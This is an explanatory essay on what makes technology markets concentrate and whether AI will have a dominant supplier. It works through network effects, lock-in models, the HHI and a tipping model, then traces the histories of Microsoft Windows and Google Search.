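# One dominant AI or many: what creates technology monopolies, and whether AI will have one

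## What counts as one AI, and what makes a market concentrate

Some technology markets end up with one dominant supplier, while others keep several for decades. Microsoft's Windows has run most desktop computers since the 1990s and Google handles most web searches, but many carmakers and airlines still compete. The market for artificial intelligence (AI) is young, and it is not yet clear whether one supplier will dominate. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek sell or give away systems that write text, program computers and carry out tasks for users. If one of these systems displaced the rest, its owner could raise prices, its mistakes would appear everywhere at once, and a great deal of power might become concentrated in one place. These are separate worries that depend on different meanings of "one AI".

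### Firms, models and agents

Someone who asks whether there will be one AI may be counting the firms that supply AI, the distinct models in use, or the independent agents that hold power, and the answer can differ depending on which they count.

Most AI products are built on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses. (A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.) Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters, and any sufficiently powerful computer that holds them can run the model. A developer can therefore run as many copies as it has chips for.

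If one company runs a million copies of a single model, there is one firm and one model, but the number of agents depends on who directs the copies. If half of them bargain for house buyers and half for sellers, each under its own customer's instructions, the copies work against one another and the power stays with the customers. If the company can redirect them all to its own purpose overnight, or if the copies come to pursue a shared aim, they act as one agent. Writers on advanced AI classify futures by who holds power rather than by market share, calling a future unipolar when one system or project holds controlling power and multipolar when several share it.

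Open-weight models also make the counts differ. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so others can run and adapt it. Fifty hosting companies might sell access to one model, and nobody could redirect every copy.

Now take five companies that each train their own model. There are five firms, and by name there are five models. But if all five models fail on the same questions, a hospital that consults all of them before a difficult decision gets little more than one opinion. There is evidence that this happens. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models on three datasets and found that the more accurate ones tend to make similar mistakes. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), earlier tests had already caught models from different providers choosing identical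 wrong answers more often than chance would produce, so that a count of providers may overstate the real variety. A more casual observation points the same way. The author of *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, an essay on the document that Anthropic wrote to shape its model Claude, put prompts to both Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT during a lecture and got answers that were more similar than different. (One exception was that ChatGPT agreed to roast a short, balding computer science professor.)

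Deciding when models are too similar is harder than these findings suggest. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any such measurement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models and on which models and questions are compared. The expected level of agreement matters because even independent people fall for the same tempting wrong answer to a trick question. If a researcher's baseline ignores how misleading each question is, ordinary agreement will look like excess agreement. The paper's experiments show that conclusions can change drastically with these choices. It seems safe to say that five providers provide fewer than five independent opinions, but not to put a single number on how many fewer.

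When many firms rely on the same model, the harm falls on people whom no single firm is considering. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan worked out the theory in 2021 under the name algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, which is that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than a set of noisier, independent judges. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, a good applicant who applies to all three has a 0.1% chance of losing every job by mistake (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three use one model with the same settings, the chance is 10%, because they all reject the same people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes the general point that the errors of a shared model become perfectly correlated across institutions. Models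 don't have to be this similar to be accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* also cites work showing that many tasks allow a range of equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

The rest of this section covers the economics of concentration, which is mostly about the number of firms. It also applies to the number of models when each firm sells its own model, but only indirectly to the number of agents.

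### The forces at work

The oldest explanation of monopoly is based on costs. A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells, while a marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. The cost of making a film is fixed, because the studio spends the same whether a thousand people stream it or ten million. The marginal cost of one more viewer is almost nothing. A firm has economies of scale when its average cost falls as its output grows, usually because it spreads a large fixed cost over more units.

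If these economies are strong enough, the market is a natural monopoly, meaning one firm can supply it at lower total cost than two or more could. Water is the standard example, because a second company would have to dig up the same street and lay a second set of pipes to serve the same households. If a set of pipes costs 100 and supplying each of 100 households costs 1 more, one company spends 200, or 2 per household. Two companies that split the street spend 300, or 3 per household.

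AI has the same general cost structure. Training a model is a fixed cost, and each answer adds a marginal cost in chip time and electricity. More than one firm can still survive if the market brings in enough money to cover the fixed cost several times over. A natural monopoly means only that a single firm is the cheapest way to supply the market. In our example, if households will pay 5 each, two water companies can both make a profit, even if the second set of pipes is wasteful. With open-weight models, fifty hosts can also share the result of one training run, so high training costs could leave the world with very few models but many firms.

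Average costs can also rise with scale. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as a country uses up its good dam sites. Diminishing returns of this kind leave room for rivals.

A second group of forces works through users. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect is direct when users want to reach one another, as with the telephone, which is useless if nobody else has one. It is indirect when having many users attracts complements, which are things people use with the product. A games console with many owners attracts more games, and the games attract more owners. The best-known case in computing is Windows and the programs written for it. Katz and Shapiro (1985) drew this distinction in *Network Externalities, Competition,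 and Compatibility* and added after-sales service as another source of network effects. They note that foreign carmakers at first sold fewer cars in the United States because buyers knew that fewer garages could repair them.

The data feedback loop resembles a network effect, but it depends on the supplier using data from its customers to improve the product. The better product attracts more use, which yields more data. A navigation app, for example, uses its drivers' phones to measure traffic. But the thousandth phone on a motorway adds far less information than the tenth, so the loop may weaken once a supplier has enough data, and a smaller rival may have enough too.

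Switching costs are what a user loses in money, time or stored data by changing supplier. Someone who moves to a new bank has to redirect a salary and a dozen regular payments, and many people stay with a mediocre bank for that reason. A default is the product that a device or program uses unless the user changes it, like the ringtone on a new phone. Defaults also keep users where they are, although changing one takes less effort. Both mainly protect firms that already have customers.

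A first-mover advantage is a lasting benefit of entering a market first. The first café in a new railway station can lease the unit beside the ticket gates, leaving later cafés with the far end of the hall. It keeps that advantage for as long as it holds the lease. A first mover generally needs something similar, such as a switching cost or a network effect, to keep its lead once competitors arrive.

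Two conditions work against concentration. One is product differentiation, where products differ in ways that matter more to some users than to others. A town can support both an Indian and an Italian restaurant because some people will want pasta however good the curry is. The other is multi-homing, where users use two or more competing products at once, as when a taxi driver keeps two ride-hailing apps open and takes whichever job comes first. Users who multi-home can try a challenger without giving up the leader.

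### Measuring concentration

Economists and regulators usually summarise the distribution of market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares. It runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly (100 squared). Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Take five invented AI companies with 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% of a market:

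1,600 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 25 = 2,750

Five equal firms would give 2,000 and six equal firms 1,667.

In the United States, *Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines calls a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission published the guidelines jointly on 18 December 2023 (Quillian and Nabili, *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*, 2025). The agencies had used 1,800 from 1982 until 2010 and then, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), raised the level at which they presume a merger illegal to 2,500. They returned to 1,800 in 2023. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats the 2023 guidelines as current.

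The threshold is part of a test for mergers and does not make a concentrated market unlawful. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30% of the market. The companies may rebut the presumption. A merger of firms with shares of a% and b% raises the index by 2ab. If the invented companies with 25% and 10% merged, the HHI would rise by 500 to 3,250 and the new firm would hold 35% of the market, so the agencies would presume harm on both grounds.

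In AI, the HHI depends on whether market shares are measured by users, revenue or something else. A company may have most of the users but a minority of the revenue if its users are mainly on a free plan and a rival sells to businesses. Multi-homing makes shares of users add up to more than 100%, so one has to count something like hours, queries or spending instead. The HHI also counts only firms, so it can miss concentration in the models they use. Fifty equal hosts of a single open-weight model have an HHI of 200, which is very competitive by the usual standard, even though all their customers use the same model.

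### Expectation and accident

An HHI measures how concentrated a market is at one moment. Predicting how concentrated it will become requires a theory of how market shares change, and most of the theory used today comes from two pieces of work from the 1980s.

Katz and Shapiro modeled what happens when several firms sell products with network effects and users must choose before they know how large each network will be. Each user is willing to pay a basic amount, which differs from person to person, plus an amount that depends on the network's expected size. Firms take these expectations as given and decide how much to sell. Katz and Shapiro then keep only the outcomes in which the expectations turn out to be correct.

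When all the products are compatible, so that users of any one can reach users of the rest, the only possible outcome is that the firms share the market equally. When the products are incompatible, the same costs and tastes can lead to different outcomes, in which all the firms survive, or a few, or only one. If users expect a firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate.

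A single firm can hold the whole market if a network of size M is worth at least M to each user. Here M is the most that anyone would pay for the product without a network, in units where a price cut of 1 brings in 1 more customer. The lone seller then sells so much that a newcomer whom nobody expects to attract users cannot charge a price above zero. Katz and Shapiro observe that a network effect acts like a fixed cost here, since both can limit the number of active firms. But a high fixed cost limits how many firms can exist, while with network effects every firm could still be active if users expected it.

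Compatibility is partly a choice. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose it, even where it would raise total welfare, while small firms tend to favour it. A small firm can sometimes achieve it alone, as Honeywell did in the 1960s with a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a monopolist may also gain from the arrival of a competitor. Users know that a monopolist will charge high prices, so they expect its network to stay small and will pay less to join it.

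W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford, was interested in how chance can decide which technology dominates. In a 1983 paper, he imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. The drivers only want to be on the same side as everyone else. Soon all the traffic keeps to one side, and nobody could have predicted which from the drivers' preferences. Arthur published the full argument in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), after four journals had rejected it over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

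In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive with every earlier adopter. Suppose, for illustration, that the natural preference is worth 9 points and each earlier adopter is worth 2. As long as neither technology leads by more than 4 adopters, users choose the one they naturally prefer, because a lead of 4 is worth only 8 points. Once A leads by 5, its lead is worth 10 points, so even users who prefer B choose A. Every later user also chooses A, and the market is locked in.

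Up to that point, each new user moves the lead up or down by one, and the two moves are equally likely. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a step-by-step restatement, describes this as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which means that the lead eventually reaches one of the barriers and stays there. In the invented example, the barriers are a lead of 5 for either side. A's chance of winning is 50% at the start and rises to 70% if the first two users are A's natural customers.

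Nothing in this process favours the better technology. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page credits Arthur with showing that the older belief that markets choose the best technology holds only under certain conditions. The usual examples of a worse technology winning are the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video format, but economists have long argued over whether either was inferior to its rivals.

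A more important objection for AI is that Arthur's model assumes technologies have no owners. The 1983 paper leaves out prices and strategy, and does not let users wait or look ahead. But AI products do have owners, and an owner with a better product and few users can sell below cost until it has more of them. This makes lock-in to a worse product less likely than in the model, though a rich incumbent can cut its prices too. Foresight doesn't necessarily prevent lock-in either, as Arthur found in 1989 that lock-in can become worse when users correctly anticipate what others will choose.

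### A tipping model, worked through

A market tips when it moves from several suppliers to one because each gain in share brings further gains. A small model that combines network effects, differentiation and quality shows when this happens.

Picture users spread evenly along a line of length 1, with product A at the left end and product B at the right. The line stands for taste. A user at distance x from A loses t·x by choosing A and t·(1 − x) by choosing B, where t is the cost of mismatch per unit of distance. Each product also gives its users a network benefit of b times its market share. The two prices are equal, and A is better than B by an amount d. If A's current share is s, then, leaving out what the two products have in common:

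value of A = d + b·s − t·x

value of B = b·(1 − s) − t·(1 − x)

Setting the two equal gives the position of the user who is indifferent between them:

x = 1/2 + (d + b·(2s − 1)) / (2t)

Everyone to the left of this point chooses A, so x is also A's next share. The market comes to rest when the next share equals the current one. Putting s in place of x and solving gives

s = 1/2 + d / (2·(t − b))

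with a cap at 100%.

This resting point is stable only if t is greater than b. Suppose A's share is 3 points above it. In the next round, the gap is 3 × b/t points. With t = 3 and b = 2, the gap shrinks to 2 points and keeps shrinking. If b is 4 instead, the gap grows to 4 points and keeps growing, and the market tips. In Wesleyan University's *ECON 321, Class 19*, students work on a close relative of this model in which the network benefit is fixed at 1 and the mismatch cost is assumed to be above 1, which is the same condition.

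With t = 3 and a modest quality advantage of d = 0.4, the outcomes are as follows.

| Network benefit b | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | A holds 57%, B holds 43% |
| 2 | A holds 70%, B holds 30% |
| 2.5 | A holds 90%, B holds 10% |
| From 2.6 to just under 3.4 | A takes the whole market from any starting share |
| 4 | A takes everything if it starts above 30%; B takes everything if A starts below 30% |
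| 8 | As with 4, but the dividing line is at 46% |

Up to a point, network effects magnify a difference in quality. A's small advantage gives it 57% of the market without network effects, 90% at b = 2.5, and all of it a little beyond that. A's users are not trapped when it has 90%, though an observer might suspect they are. A is the better product, and B keeps the users whose tastes lie closest to it. Starting shares affect the outcome only when b is greater than t + d, which is 3.4 here. At b = 4, A has the whole market after ten rounds if it starts with 35% of users, but if it starts with 25%, it has lost everyone to the worse product after seven. As b grows further, the starting share A needs to win approaches 50%, and the quality difference hardly matters.

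The model also gives the advantage a late entrant needs. Suppose B arrived first and has every user, with b still at 4. A newcomer gains its first customers only if its advantage d exceeds b − t, which is 1, or two and a half times A's advantage of 0.4. If A has already reached a 20% share, it needs an advantage of just over 0.6 to keep growing. A discount of slightly more than 0.2 makes up the difference, and once A's share passes 30%, it can withdraw the discount and still win. Arthur's model leaves out this subsidy. The calculation assumes that B does not respond with a discount of its own.

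The model assumes that everyone buys exactly one product, that prices stay equal unless we change them by hand, and that users consider current shares but not where those shares are going. If users acted on expectations, as they do in Katz and Shapiro's model, the 30% line would no longer determine the outcome. At b = 4, a shared belief that everybody will choose A would prove correct from any starting point, and so would the same belief about B. The model also assumes that the products are incompatible, so A's users get no benefit from B's users. If the products were fully compatible, both would offer the same network benefit, so it would not affect the choice between them and A would be back at 57%.

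The assumption that everyone buys one product fits AI assistants least well, since a person can keep two open in neighbouring browser tabs. Suppose that a fraction m of users, spread evenly along the line, use both products. They add equally to both networks, so only the remaining users can give either product an advantage, and b in the formulas becomes b·(1 − m). At b = 4, the worse product could win when everyone used only one. If slightly more than 15% of users use both, the effective b falls below 3.4 and A wins from any starting point. Above 35%, it falls below 2.6 and both products survive. At 50%, it is 2, and A settles at 70% of those who use only one product.

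## Windows: how one operating system won and where its hold ended

Personal computers are the best-known example of a market that tipped to one supplier. By the late 1990s, Microsoft supplied at least 95% of the operating systems for the standard kind of personal computer. An operating system manages a computer's hardware and lets other programs, called applications, run on it. Microsoft's monopoly covered only this layer of the industry. Many firms built the computers, thousands wrote applications, and most of them had plenty of competition.

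### How Microsoft got there

Gary Kildall, a computer scientist in California, wrote an operating system called CP/M in 1974, before Microsoft had one, and started a company, Digital Research, to sell it. He later moved the code that depended on a particular machine into a small separate part, so that a programmer could adapt CP/M to a new computer in a few hours. One application could then run on computers from many makers, which gave software companies a bigger market. About 200 computer models ran CP/M by 1980, according to *Early Digital Research CP/M Source Code* (Laws, 2014), and Digital Research claimed more than a million users by 1982. Despite its head start, users and applications, CP/M had lost its dominance by the mid-1980s.

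In 1980, IBM was developing a personal computer around a newer type of Intel chip, and in August its staff visited Digital Research to ask about a version of the CP/M operating system for it. Accounts of the visit differ, but the companies did not agree on terms. According to ITPro's *The true story behind the IBM Personal Computer*, IBM wanted to buy the rights outright for $250,000, while Digital Research's Gary Kildall wanted to keep his usual $10 per licence. IBM turned to Microsoft, which had around 40 employees and was already supplying a programming language for the new machine.

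When Microsoft signed a contract in November 1980, it had no operating system to deliver. It licensed one called 86-DOS from another small company for $25,000, then bought all the rights the following summer for $50,000 more (Shustek, 2014, *Microsoft MS-DOS early source code*). The programmer Tim Paterson had written 86-DOS because the CP/M version for the new chips was late, and he gave it commands similar to CP/M's and some of the same programming interfaces. IBM put its PC on sale in August 1981. IBM also offered CP/M, but charged $240 a copy for it and $40 for Microsoft's DOS.

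The most valuable part of the deal was Microsoft's right to sell the same software to other companies. Trifunovic's *When the IBM PC Came to Town* quotes Paul Allen, Microsoft's co-founder, recalling that he and Bill Gates gave up a royalty on each copy in return for that freedom. IBM was already fighting an antitrust case and readily agreed. Because IBM had built its PC from standard parts, other companies could build machines that ran the same programs, and Microsoft licensed its system to them as MS-DOS. Each clone sold added a user to Microsoft's base, even if it took a sale from IBM. IBM PCs and their clones first passed half of the personal computer market in 1986, according to Ars Technica figures quoted in OSNews' *30 years of personal computer market share figures*.

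Windows began in 1985 as a graphical layer on top of MS-DOS, with icons and a mouse in place of typed commands. Later versions took over more of the operating system's work, and Windows 95 outsold every earlier version. Each version could run programs written for earlier ones, so Microsoft could replace its own product without losing the existing applications.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* (1999) put Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs above 90% in every year of the preceding decade, and at 95% or more in the last couple of years. If Apple's Mac is included, the share was still well above 80%. The U.S. Department of Justice (1998) said in a May complaint that Windows itself was on over 80% of Intel-based PCs in use and more than 90% of new ones. A 95% share alone adds 9,025 points to the HHI, five times the level at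 which American regulators now call a market highly concentrated.

### The applications barrier to entry

The federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. In his findings in the case, *United States v. Microsoft*, the judge called the main obstacle to a rival the "applications barrier to entry." The term describes an indirect network effect from a newcomer's point of view.

The barrier starts with developers. Windows gives applications thousands of ready-made routines, called application programming interfaces (APIs), for jobs such as drawing a box on the screen. Each operating system has different APIs, so adapting a program to a second system is slow and expensive. Most of the cost of writing software is fixed, and a developer can't recover it if the program fails. Developers therefore write first for the system with the most users and adapt a program for another only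 if they expect the extra sales to cover the cost.

Users prefer the system with the most applications, and the court counted more than 70,000 for Windows. Someone buying a computer in 1999 might take up genealogy a year later, or dislike the first accounting program they tried, and Windows was the most likely to have a program that suited them. Buyers also wanted new versions of their favourite programs promptly, and those came out for Windows first.

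A new operating system has to win over users and developers at once. Suppose that adapting an application to it costs $1 million, that 1% of the system's users will buy the application, and that each sale earns $20. The developer breaks even at 5 million users. If the system has only 2 million, the developer would take in $400,000 and lose $600,000, so nobody adapts anything. If all the developers moved together, the system might attract 10 million users and each developer would make a profit of $1 million. But each developer would rather let others go first, and users are waiting for the applications.

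The District Court considered several ways around this. A developer might write for a new system early to be its only seller of spreadsheets, for example. The court accepted that this attracts some developers, but once one firm has claimed each popular category, others have less reason to follow, and the system may be left with few programs. The system's maker could also pay developers to write for it, but paying enough of them would cost far more than it could expect to earn. Or it could copy the Windows APIs so that Windows programs would run unchanged, but there were thousands of these APIs and Microsoft kept adding more.

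IBM had the money to try all this but failed. It launched OS/2 Warp in late 1994 and spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers and copy part of the Windows APIs. At its peak, OS/2 had about 2,500 applications and 10% of the market for Intel-compatible PC operating systems. IBM stopped courting developers in 1996 and kept OS/2 for a niche of business customers, mainly banks. In 1995, IBM calculated that its own computer division would lose 70% to 90% of its sales volume if it did not load Windows 95 on its machines, according to the findings reprinted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Applications Barrier to Entry* (2006).

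Smaller systems could survive if people could use them without giving up Windows. BeOS, a system for working with sound and video, had about 750,000 users and only 1,000 applications. Nearly all of its users kept Windows on the same computer, which started in Windows unless they chose otherwise. This multi-homing did little to threaten Windows because users still needed it for everything else. Linux, a free system written largely by volunteers, had between 10 and 15 million users, most of whom ran it on servers.

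Some economists and commentators rejected the court's account. Liebowitz (2000), in *Windows and the "Applications Barrier to Entry"*, called the chicken-and-egg problem at its centre a "serious economic fiction". The Cato Institute compared the court's figure of 70,000 applications with Amazon's catalogue. After excluding duplicates, programs for other systems, games and educational titles, it found no more than 1,300 different desktop applications for Windows. The court's figure may well have been inflated. But the same exclusions would probably shrink the lists for OS/2 and the Mac too, and buyers care whether the programs they want will exist, whatever the total.

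Microsoft raised a harder objection on appeal, arguing that it had also spent heavily to win developers, so the barrier might be an ordinary cost of doing business. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit replied in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) that Microsoft had never had to enter against a rival with so many users and applications. CP/M had dominated its market, but with about a million users it was a much smaller obstacle than Windows was in the late 1990s. IBM's new machine also helped Microsoft's product overtake CP/M.

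### What contracts and bundling added

The applications barrier would have protected Windows even without Microsoft's misconduct, but that misconduct makes it hard to say how much of the monopoly came from network effects alone.

The fate of DR-DOS, which Digital Research sold after CP/M faded, helps to separate the effect of the applications barrier from that of Microsoft's contracts. DR-DOS could run programs written for MS-DOS, so the barrier did little to stop it, and the contracts did more. From 1988 until July 1994, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, Microsoft induced many PC makers to sign "per processor" licences. A maker with such a licence paid Microsoft for every computer it sold with a given chip, even if the computer had a different operating system. If the fee were $20 and a rival system cost $15, a maker that chose the rival would pay $35 per computer, compared with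 $20 for Microsoft's system alone.

Microsoft's staff knew that its licences were taking potential customers from Digital Research (DRI). Lawyers for a company suing Microsoft quoted an internal report from October 1990 in a statement of facts hosted on digitalresearch.biz: "Another DRI prospect bites the dust with a per processor DOS agreement." The government sued Microsoft over its licensing contracts on 15 July 1994 (Federal Register, 1994), and the company settled.

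Microsoft's market share did not fall after it gave up these licences, and by the end of the decade its share had reached at least 95%. This suggests the applications barrier was by then strong enough to keep Microsoft dominant without them. The licences probably mattered more in earlier years, when PC makers could have bought a compatible system from someone else.

The 1998 case concerned a different threat, a type of software called middleware. Netscape's web browser, Navigator, and Sun Microsystems' programming technology, Java, both ran on several operating systems and offered developers their own APIs. An application that relied only on those APIs would run on any computer that had Navigator or Java, with or without Windows. If enough developers wrote such applications, buyers could choose an operating system on price and quality.

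The Court of Appeals held that Microsoft had broken the law to keep this from happening:

- It barred PC makers from removing the icon for its own browser, Internet Explorer, and from promoting other browsers when a customer first started the machine.
- It left Explorer out of the Windows tool for removing programs and mixed its code with the operating system's, so that deleting the browser's files would cripple Windows.
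- It made exclusive deals with 14 of the 15 largest internet access providers in North America. It also got Apple to make Explorer the Mac's default browser after threatening to cancel the Mac version of Office.
- It misled Java developers into writing programs that ran only on Windows, and put pressure on Intel to stop helping Sun.

The judges accepted some of what Microsoft had done, including giving Explorer away and building a version of Java that ran faster on Windows but did not work with Sun's. They also reversed a ruling that Microsoft had tried to monopolise the browser market, sent a claim about bundling back to the lower court, and threw out an order to split the company in two.

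Microsoft's conduct against Navigator and Java cannot explain how its monopoly began, because its share had been above 90% for years before Navigator appeared in December 1994. Nobody knows how much longer the conduct made the monopoly last. The trial judge did not find enough evidence that the two products would already have brought real competition if Microsoft had left them alone. The appeal judges still ruled against Microsoft, reasoning that crushing young rivals can help a monopolist keep its power and that nobody can reconstruct how the market would have developed otherwise.

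### The phone

Both courts considered phones and set them aside. The District Court wrote in 1999 that some people might soon use handheld devices for e-mail and browsing, but that most would buy them in addition to a PC. Most people did keep their PCs, but they came to do much of their computing on other devices.

Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and opened its App Store in 2008, the year the first phone with Google's Android system went on sale. By August 2012, people were adopting mobile devices far faster than they had ever adopted desktop computers, according to an Ars Technica analysis quoted by OSNews. StatCounter, which estimates market shares from visits to web pages, recorded more use of Android than of Windows for the first time in March 2017, by 37.93% to 37.91%. Windows still dominated the desktop, as Cook (2018) observed in *Rise and fall of the Windows Empire*, but the desktop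 had become a smaller part of computing.

According to StatCounter, Windows had roughly 70% of desktop use worldwide in 2025, while Android had a little over 70% of phone use and Apple's iOS had nearly all the rest. Shares of 72% and 28% would give an HHI of 5,968, so the phone market is also highly concentrated, though it is split between two systems.

Windows applications were little use on a phone because they had been written for a keyboard, a mouse and an Intel-compatible chip, and a phone had none of these. In the tipping model's terms, the network benefit that favoured Windows was close to zero on phones. Microsoft had been selling smartphone software for several years when the iPhone appeared, but it did not release its answer, Windows Phone, until late 2010. By then developers were writing for iOS and Android, and Microsoft faced the same kind of barrier that had protected Windows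 on the PC.

Windows Phone never got much beyond 3% or 4% of worldwide smartphone sales. Instagram released an app for it about three years after its iPhone app, Snapchat never released one, and Google blocked a YouTube app that Microsoft had written. Joe Belfiore, a Microsoft executive, said in October 2017 that the company had paid developers and even written apps for them, but that there were too few users for most companies to invest. IBM had run into the same problem with OS/2. Microsoft stopped supporting its last phone system around the end of 2019.

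Two systems survived on phones because iOS and Android both grew large enough to attract developers, and other systems did not. The hypothetical developer from earlier needs 5 million users to justify adapting an application. iOS and Android each had hundreds of millions, so most developers of popular apps wrote for both. A system that large loses few applications when a rival has more users, while a system that stays too small gets very few. The applications barrier is therefore better understood as a minimum size, and several systems can survive if the market is big enough for each of them to reach it. iPhone owners also tend to spend more on apps, which made iOS more attractive to developers than its share of users would suggest.

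The two systems also appealed to different buyers. Apple makes its own phones and charges a lot for them. Google let any manufacturer use Android without a licence fee, so Android phones came in many sizes and at many prices. Someone with $100 could buy an Android phone but not a new iPhone. Microsoft, which charged manufacturers for Windows Phone until 2014, had no comparable group of buyers to itself.

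Something similar has loosened Windows's hold on the desktop. Much of what people once did in installed programs now happens on websites, which work just as well on a Mac. The trial judge had said this could erode the applications barrier, though he thought it was years away. With Macs included, Microsoft had well above 80% of the market in 1999, compared with about 70% for Windows in 2025. The drop fits this explanation, although the first figure is a share of operating system licences and the second is a share of web visits.

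An AI company could build a barrier like Microsoft's if other firms wrote software that depended on its model and was hard to move to another model. The phone market is the better comparison if moving is easy, or if several models have enough users to be worth supporting.

### The antitrust case or the new device

People still disagree about whether the antitrust case or the smartphone did more to end Microsoft's dominance. The settlement after the appeal gave PC makers more freedom to install and promote rival software, and required Microsoft to disclose some of its APIs. A court approved it in 2002, and it ran until 2011. During those years Google expanded and Apple launched the iPhone, and people who credit the case argue that an unrestrained Microsoft would have used Windows against both.

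Buyers of the first iPhones had to connect them to a computer running Apple's iTunes, and for most people that computer ran Windows. Microsoft could have made this difficult, as it had obstructed Netscape. We can only guess whether it would have done so without the antitrust case.

Bill Gates said in November 2019 that the antitrust case had distracted him, and that without it people would be using Microsoft's phone system instead of Android. Earlier that year he had blamed Microsoft's failure in phones on his own mismanagement. Both explanations may be true, though it is more comfortable for him to blame the lawsuit.

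The main evidence against giving the case most of the credit is the desktop. The settlement was about operating systems for PCs, and Windows was still dominant there when it expired. The Court of Appeals had itself warned that legal remedies might come too late, since six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry", and that innovation can displace an entrenched product by altering the whole field. CP/M had already fallen this way in the 1980s, without any lawsuit to break its hold. (Antitrust law may have played a part even then, since IBM's legal troubles made it readier to let Microsoft sell DOS to others.)

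The smartphone looks like a larger cause than the antitrust case, because it explains why Microsoft lost the phone market but kept the desktop. The case can't easily explain both, but it may still have helped weaken Microsoft's hold by stopping the company from using its old methods against companies that were small at the time.

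## Google Search: scale, defaults and a late entrant that won

Google was one of those small companies, and it entered the search market late. When Larry Page and Sergey Brin, two doctoral students at Stanford, founded it in September 1998, people could already search the web with AltaVista, Excite, Lycos and several others, and Yahoo was one of the most visited sites in the world. By 2009, Google handled 80% of searches in the United States. It has stayed far ahead since, even though a dissatisfied user can switch to another search engine in seconds. This section counts firms that run general search engines, which cover the whole web rather than one shop or library.

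### How Google overtook AltaVista and Yahoo

Yahoo began in 1994 as a directory whose staff sorted websites into categories by hand. This worked well while the web was small, but the staff couldn't keep up as it grew. AltaVista, launched by the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation in December 1995, used software to copy pages and let people search their full text. It was fast and covered a lot of the web, but it ranked pages largely by the words on them. Site owners could attract more visitors by repeating a phrase such as "cheap flights" a hundred times in white text on a white background.

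Page and Brin's method, PageRank, also used the links between pages. A link works as a vote for the page it leads to, and the vote counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score. Each page's score is divided equally among the pages it links to. For three pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A, the simplest version of the method gives scores of 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. A and B each have one incoming link, but A gets all of C's score, while B gets only half of A's. Links from important sites were much harder to fake than words on a page, though people soon began selling links.

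Several of Google's rivals were losing interest in search because they earned money from banner adverts on their own pages, and a good search engine sends people away. AltaVista and Excite turned themselves into portals, with news, e-mail and shopping around the search box. Excite passed up a chance to buy Google for under $1 million in 1999. Yahoo hired Google in 2000 to supply its search results, which introduced Yahoo's visitors to a competitor. By the time Yahoo switched to its own search technology in 2004, Google had become the more popular search engine.

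Google faced no equivalent of the applications barrier. An AltaVista user lost nothing when other people left, and could use Google for one search and AltaVista for the next. In the tipping model from the first section, the network benefit b was close to zero, so a newcomer with a better product could win customers from its first day.

Google was late to search advertising too. GoTo.com had been auctioning places in its search results since 1998, charging advertisers only when someone clicked. Google adopted this kind of auction in 2002, but ranked adverts by the bid multiplied by the chance of a click. If one advertiser bids $2 and 1% of people click, each showing earns 2 cents on average. If another bids $1 and 4% click, each showing earns 4 cents, so Google would place the $1 bidder higher. This ranking made Google more money and gave users more relevant adverts.

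### Why the lead lasted

The Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. According to his opinion, Google handled nearly 90% of American searches in 2020, and Microsoft's Bing about 6%. On mobile devices, Google's share was almost 95%. Google's overall share alone adds about 8,000 points to the HHI.

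Those queries are useful because people's clicks show which results were good. If most people who search for "jaguar speed" click on results about the animal rather than the car, the engine can rank those results higher. Even a small engine gets plenty of clicks on popular searches, but it gets few on rare ones. Judge Mehta found that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing does in over 17 years, which makes Google roughly 16 times as fast. At that ratio, a search made 16 times a month on Google is made about once a month on Bing. He cited an analysis of 3.7 million distinct search phrases, in which 93% had appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

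A search engine also needs an index, a huge record of which pages exist and what they contain. The cost of building and updating it depends mainly on the size of the web and hardly at all on the number of users. Suppose an index costs $3 billion a year. That works out to 0.1 cents per search for an engine with 3 trillion searches a year, and 1.5 cents for one with 200 billion. Smaller companies often avoid this cost by buying results from a larger one. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, for example, have long relied on Bing for most of their results, so there are more search engines than independent indexes.

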